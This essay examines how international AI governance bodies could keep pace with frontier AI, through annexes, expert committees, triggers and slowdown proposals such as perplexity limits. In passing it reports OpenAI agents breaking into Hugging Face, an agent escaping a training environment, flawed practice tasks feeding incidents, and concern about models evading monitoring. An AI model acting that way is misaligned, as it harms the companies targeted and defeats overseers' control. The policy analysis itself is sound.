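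Chesterman, the principal researcher for the advisory group that proposed the UN panel, wrote that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis." The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency emerged after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. He accepted that swift action is sometimes possible without such a disaster, citing the ozone treaty.

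Only a major change without a crisis would refute the claim that a crisis is necessary. The World Bank's turn to poverty in the late 1960s is a fairly good candidate, since no single shock forced it, but it changed the purpose of an existing body without giving that body new power over its members. WAICO is a new organization that followed no crisis, but it also has little power. So the claim holds up best if "major change" means that governments accept new constraints. Even the ozone treaty fits fairly well, because the findings over Antarctica alarmed governments two years before they adopted the treaty.

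Governments don't always act quickly after a crisis either. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but the treaty that requires countries to destroy their stocks took effect only in 1997.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a small test of the claim. In September the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has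 a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

The break-in probably wasn't the main cause of the announced incident channel. If it was, the two months between them would be a faster response than any change in the earlier sections. TNW's report on the Shanghai signing in mid-July mentioned that the two governments were already preparing their first official AI talks under Trump, which was too early for a considered response to the break-in. The Biden administration had held a round of talks with China in May 2024. Cybersecurity worries had also been growing in Washington since the spring, after Anthropic released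 Claude Mythos Preview, and Chesterman thought they were starting to change the government's attitude. The break-in may have given both governments another reason to announce something, and may have suggested the incident channel, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

The response with legal force came from California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Like the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, the lawsuit used existing national powers over a domestic company.

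The break-in killed nobody and mainly damaged companies, so it was far smaller than the disasters on Chesterman's list. If his claim is right, it was never likely to produce a new body with real powers. The two leading governments turned first to a direct line to each other. Participants in the July discussion had expected the UN General Assembly to achieve little that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. An incident channel could start that cooperation. For the channel to be useful, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one, and then use it even when the incident embarrasses one of them.

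## What could close the gap in speed?

Governments could close the gap between frontier AI and international bodies by making the bodies quicker or by slowing AI down to a pace the bodies can follow. Lawyers and political scientists have mostly worked on the first option. In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a version of the second.

### Making the bodies quicker

The quick cases suggest putting the purposes, voting rules and basic duties in a short treaty that members ratify once and rarely need to change, and the numbers, tests and lists in annexes that change by tacit acceptance. Civil aviation has worked roughly this way since the 1940s. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards as annexes to a 1944 treaty, and a government that can't meet a standard has to notify the organization.

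The drawback of tacit acceptance is that governments consent in advance to rules they haven't seen. A parliament that ratified the treaty usually gets no vote on the annex, and a small ministry may fail to object only because nobody there had time to read it. Drafters also have to decide what counts as technical. Lowering a capability threshold looks technical, but if it brings a country's leading AI company under inspection, that country's government will treat it as political. Tacit acceptance also doesn't help members agree in the first place, which is why the rules for autonomous ships are still years away.

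Drafters can also put dates in the rules. A review clause requires members to reconsider a rule on a fixed schedule, as the ozone treaty's members do at least every four years. An expiry clause ends a rule unless members renew it. Both help with outdated rules that survive because nobody gets around to changing them, but an expiry clause also gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. From 2009 a panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council renewed each year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later.

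For AI, it would be safer to let numerical thresholds expire but keep reporting and inspection duties in force until members vote to end them. Members could also agree that an expired threshold reverts to a stricter one. Governments that dislike strict rules would then have a reason to negotiate a new threshold.

Members can probably save the most time by agreeing on a response before they need it, so that certain steps follow without a vote when AI systems pass a measured level of capability. But they could choose the wrong trigger. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank set up an insurance scheme that would pay out automatically once an epidemic met set conditions. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people but never met it, so the insurance paid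 nothing. For COVID-19 it paid about $196 million, in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world.

Deaths are easier to define than AI capability. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that nobody has a good scale for AI capability, meaning one on which every unit represents the same improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores are related to capability but can distort it badly. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving. It is a smaller problem for triggers, which only require ranking more dangerous models above less dangerous ones, though even that can fail. It would be sensible to attach triggers mainly to steps that would do little harm in a false alarm, such as extra testing or an emergency meeting.

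A body that relies on published studies will get its measurements late. It could instead employ a permanent technical staff with access to the models, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs inspectors. Such a staff would be expensive, since the body would be competing with AI companies for the same people, and it would hold secrets that companies and intelligence services want to protect. It would also still depend on permission. IAEA members may reject individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there.

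### AI tools for the staff

Staff of international bodies already use AI to find and sort information. The World Bank's evaluators used it to trace the citations in project documents, and in October 2025 WHO added more AI to the system its staff use to scan public sources for signs of outbreaks. Few bodies have published much about using AI to draft reports or legal texts, so it is hard to say how common that is. Current models could do more, such as sorting and comparing all the written submissions to the Geneva Dialogue in hours.

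AI tools could also help with enforcement. According to Chesterman, Maas's book surveys possible uses in monitoring arms control, human rights and environmental law. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine large training runs closely without exposing a company's or country's secrets.

These tools also have drawbacks. A summary can contain an error that no reader catches by checking the source. A body that used a leading company's model to review evidence about that company's products would have a conflict of interest, and some governments would distrust any model built in a rival country. Most importantly, reading is seldom the main cause of delay. Better tools would not shorten governments' line-by-line approval of the climate panel's summaries, or settle the dispute over who pays when countries share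 pathogens.

### One threshold, three routes

A made-up example shows how much the legal route could matter. Suppose a treaty requires its members to arrange outside tests of every model that scores above 60 percent on an agreed set of hacking tasks. Testers then find that models scoring 40 percent can already break into poorly protected company networks, so the threshold has to come down. Assume the testers need two months to establish this, and companies and national authorities need three months to act on the new threshold once it binds them. Those five months are the same whichever route members use to lower the threshold.

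If the number is in the treaty itself, members have to amend the treaty. Agreeing on an amendment within 18 months would be quick for a treaty, and ratification might take another 25 months, as it did for the ozone amendment of 1990. If the number is in an annex, members might wait six months for their next yearly meeting, and the change could bind everyone eight months later, as happened with the ozone adjustment agreed on the same day as that amendment. Members could instead authorize an expert committee to change the number within set limits. The committee might decide in a month, and members could then have three months to object, as European lawmakers normally do when the European Commission changes the computing threshold in the AI Act.

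| Route | Noticing | Agreeing | Entry into force | Practice | Total lag | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty amendment | 2 months | 18 | 25 | 3 | 48 months | 116 times | About 4,100 times |
| Annex | 2 months | 6 | 8 | 3 | 19 months | 7 times | 27 times |
| Delegated experts | 2 months | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 months | 2.4 times | 5 times |

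Under the earlier standard, members could accept rules written for AI systems with a tenth of the current time horizon. That allows a lag of 13 to 23 months, depending on how fast AI improves. The amendment takes years longer than that. The annex is fast enough only if AI improves at the slower rate, and the expert committee is fast enough at either rate.

Five of the committee's nine months are unrelated to legal procedure. Standing staff with access to models could shorten the first two months. Members could save another three months by letting an urgent change take effect immediately and lapse unless they confirm it.

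The annex figures assume that no powerful member resists. Russia's objection, for example, added about eight months to the listing of the Novichoks. The expert route is the most speculative, because governments have seldom given an international committee that kind of power over anything a major state cares about. They might accept it more readily if the committee could move the number only within a narrow range, but AI systems could then outgrow that range more easily.

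### One body or many

The mechanisms above could be part of very different organizations. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, described four organizational models, each based on existing bodies.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulty they foresaw | Closest thing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | The climate and biodiversity panels | Little research to draw on, and political pressure | The UN's scientific panel |
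| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Standards that lag behind AI, and persuading states to join | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Spreading dangerous technology along with useful technology | Part of WAICO's planned work |
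| AI Safety Project | Do large-scale safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing researchers away from the companies | The network of national AI safety institutes, which has no shared laboratory |

Governments have come closest to adopting the models that require the least of them. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach scientific agreement, and thought the pace of change might call for less formal panels. The UN's panel partly supports their view. It worked quickly because governments don't approve its text, but leading governments have felt free to ignore it.

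The governance organization is the model most relevant to frontier AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that international standard-setting is slow, and suggested that the organization work with faster expert bodies. They also thought smaller groups of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first, with wider membership where lasting agreement matters more. To persuade other countries to join, members could make access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on joining. They could also refuse AI imports from countries that the organization has not certified, as governments already refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards.

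Many designs for new AI bodies already exist. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review that Maas co-wrote, covered 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. It cautioned that states now tend to extend existing rules and organizations rather than create new ones. It also listed open design questions, including how a body should update its mandate as AI develops, which is the question that matters most for speed.

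Another question was how far to centralize. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp had weighed this in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of bodies in other fields. A single organization would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work, and be cheaper for poor countries, which can't send delegations to a dozen forums. It might also prevent forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them. In the 1980s, rich countries dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property agency moved patent rules into trade talks, where they had more leverage.

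However, a central body may be slow and brittle, and a bad design would be hard to undo. The stricter its rules, the fewer states will join. Cihon and his coauthors concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a poor one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for some time, and it has.

Narrow bodies have generally adapted faster. The ozone treaty and the chemical weapons treaty each had one subject and a procedure suited to it, whereas WHO's members had to settle vaccines, trade and development in a single pandemic agreement. A system of separate bodies can also survive the failure of one of them. However, it may leave no body responsible for a particular danger, as is currently the case for loss of control over AI agents. These are reasons to make one small body responsible for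 frontier AI and leave other AI subjects to existing organizations.

Some experts want more central direction. A 2025 program led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that fragmentation was holding back cooperation and proposed a framework centered on the UN. To show the urgency, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cited a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures came from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the rise reflects more coverage of AI. The conference is an organization based in Beijing, and its plan resembles the Chinese government's position that the UN should be at the center.

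### Who would build it?

Unlike those who want one blueprint, Maas offered no single roadmap in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He started from the existing regime complex and argued, in Chesterman's summary, that overlapping bodies let governments experiment and learn from one another. He was skeptical of banning particular AI techniques, because most have both civilian and military uses, and proposed rules about capabilities instead. He wanted designs that could survive changes in technology, law and international politics.

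Chesterman objects that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power. In a book of over 600 pages about architecture, he counted more than 400 uses of "we" and no mention of an architect. He pointed out that explaining why "we" need global rules does not explain why the governments and companies that hold power would create them. When the UN discussed the matter in 2024, it found neither support nor money for anything ambitious. How states use their power also depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the trained parameters of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce them.

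This is a good reason to distrust any plan that begins with all governments agreeing. It also affects every mechanism described above, because an annex changes quickly only when the dominant coalition wants it to, and an expert committee keeps its powers only as long as the largest members tolerate it. Treaties also bind states rather than companies, so somebody still has to make the developers comply.

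Design still matters despite this objection, as the two ozone measures of 1990 show. Power largely decides whether anything happens, and design then affects how long it takes and how easily members can correct it. Chesterman himself thought two rules were missing. One would have governments draw red lines around AI that people could not control or contain, and the other would keep every AI system's actions attributable to a person, a company or a state. Both are broad rules about outcomes, so neither would need updating with each new model.

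### Slowing AI down

Instead of speeding up the bodies, companies could hold AI back. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. For the measurement he proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each word that actually came next. Then, for N words:

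loss = −(1 ÷ N) × (sum of ln p over all N words)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.)

On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

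Those are the hard parts of any agreement, so the proposal is closer to a statement of principle than to a design. There is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to pause its own work. According to Constantin, the company says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different proposal the same day. The technology outlet InfoQ reported that he wants a mandatory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable new model could be used to improve future frontier models. Regulators could extend the wait. Amodei aims to stop AI systems from building their successors so fast that nobody understands the result. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and has delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks.

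Even a moderate slowdown would help. To meet the same one-tenth standard, the doubling time must be at least the body's lag divided by 3.3, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. The 19-month annex route would need a doubling time of nearly 6 months, compared with the 3.6 months reported in November. The 48-month treaty amendment would need more than 14 months, or a quarter of the November pace. Quicker procedures and a slower pace therefore work best together. Nobody knows how much either company's proposal would lengthen the doubling time.

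### Measuring a limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

A limit on perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks and receive feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss or perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

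The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its practice tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

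The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrated the gaming problem with the letter Z. A company could train an excellent model never to use that letter. The model would then give zero probability to any Z in the test text, which would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expected subtler ones. They thought auditors would have to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train models further to bring out hidden abilities.

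They still supported a limit as a first standard that others could improve, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. That seems right, since Kaplan's objections are mainly reasons to add other measures. But relying on perplexity alone would be a mistake, because Larsen and colleagues also thought reinforcement learning alone might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human.

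The measure is changing quickly. OpenAI's figures covered 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Anyone who set a limit in 2025 by extrapolating the old trend would have expected models to take years to reach a point they reached in months.

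### Checking and cheating

Even if companies agreed on the measures, they and their governments would still need to trust one another. Ho and colleagues warned that states may refuse to join a strict agreement for fear that others will secretly cheat or that inspectors will pass on confidential information. Negotiations over inspection have always been difficult, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on any inspections.

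Large training runs are easier to detect than a biological laboratory, because they need big data centers and chips from a few suppliers. But an inspector who knows how much computing power a company used still doesn't know the model's perplexity or what it learned in reinforcement learning. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level was also falling about tenfold every two years when Ho and colleagues wrote. If that continues, many others will be able to build a model within several years that only a few companies can build today.

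The rewards for cheating could also grow over time. A company that stops at a limit can keep discovering better training methods without using them, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the company later breaks the agreement, or a rival steals its methods, progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit this research too, but that would be much harder to verify. They still think delay is worthwhile, because the extra time may matter more than the faster catch-up afterward.

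A company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may also break antitrust law unless governments approve it. Many people also doubt the companies' motives. InfoQ quoted users who suspected that both companies wanted a slowdown to protect themselves from Google, Chinese developers and freely available models. That doesn't make the risk less real, but it is a good reason not to let the companies that proposed a limit decide whether they have met it.

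Governments would have to do the enforcing, and some have begun to discuss a deal. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. His government's AI Security Institute reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The G20 has a useful precedent in its 2018 request to FATF, which extended its rules to cryptocurrency within seven months. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. FATF's members also had far less to lose than those two countries, which would give up an advantage they both consider vital if they held back frontier AI.

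### The price of speed

Governments slow international bodies down partly to protect themselves and their citizens, so moving faster is not always an improvement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Security Council committee quickly added names to a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and every UN member had to freeze their assets. The people listed had no hearing and often never learned the evidence against them. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, sued in Europe, and in 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU rule that had frozen his money, as it applied to him. The Security Council then appointed an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. A committee that can change AI rules within weeks would need a process for appealing its decisions from the start.

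Faster decisions also give experts more influence. A small group with a month to decide will depend on people who understand the latest models, and most of those people work for the developers. Banking regulators made a similar choice in 2004, when they let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The banks knew their risks best, but they also benefited from low estimates. In 2017, after the financial crisis, the regulators agreed to limit how much banks could gain by using their own models. OpenAI's perplexity figures have the same problem, since they come from its own test on its own code. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, which would be a first step.

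The last problem is that mistakes can persist. Chesterman's example is the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from 1984. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting a personal website at work, and the Supreme Court didn't narrow it until 2021. A limit based on perplexity could become just as outdated if developers stop building systems that learn mainly by predicting text. An early rule is much less dangerous if members can repeal it by the same quick procedure they used to adopt it.
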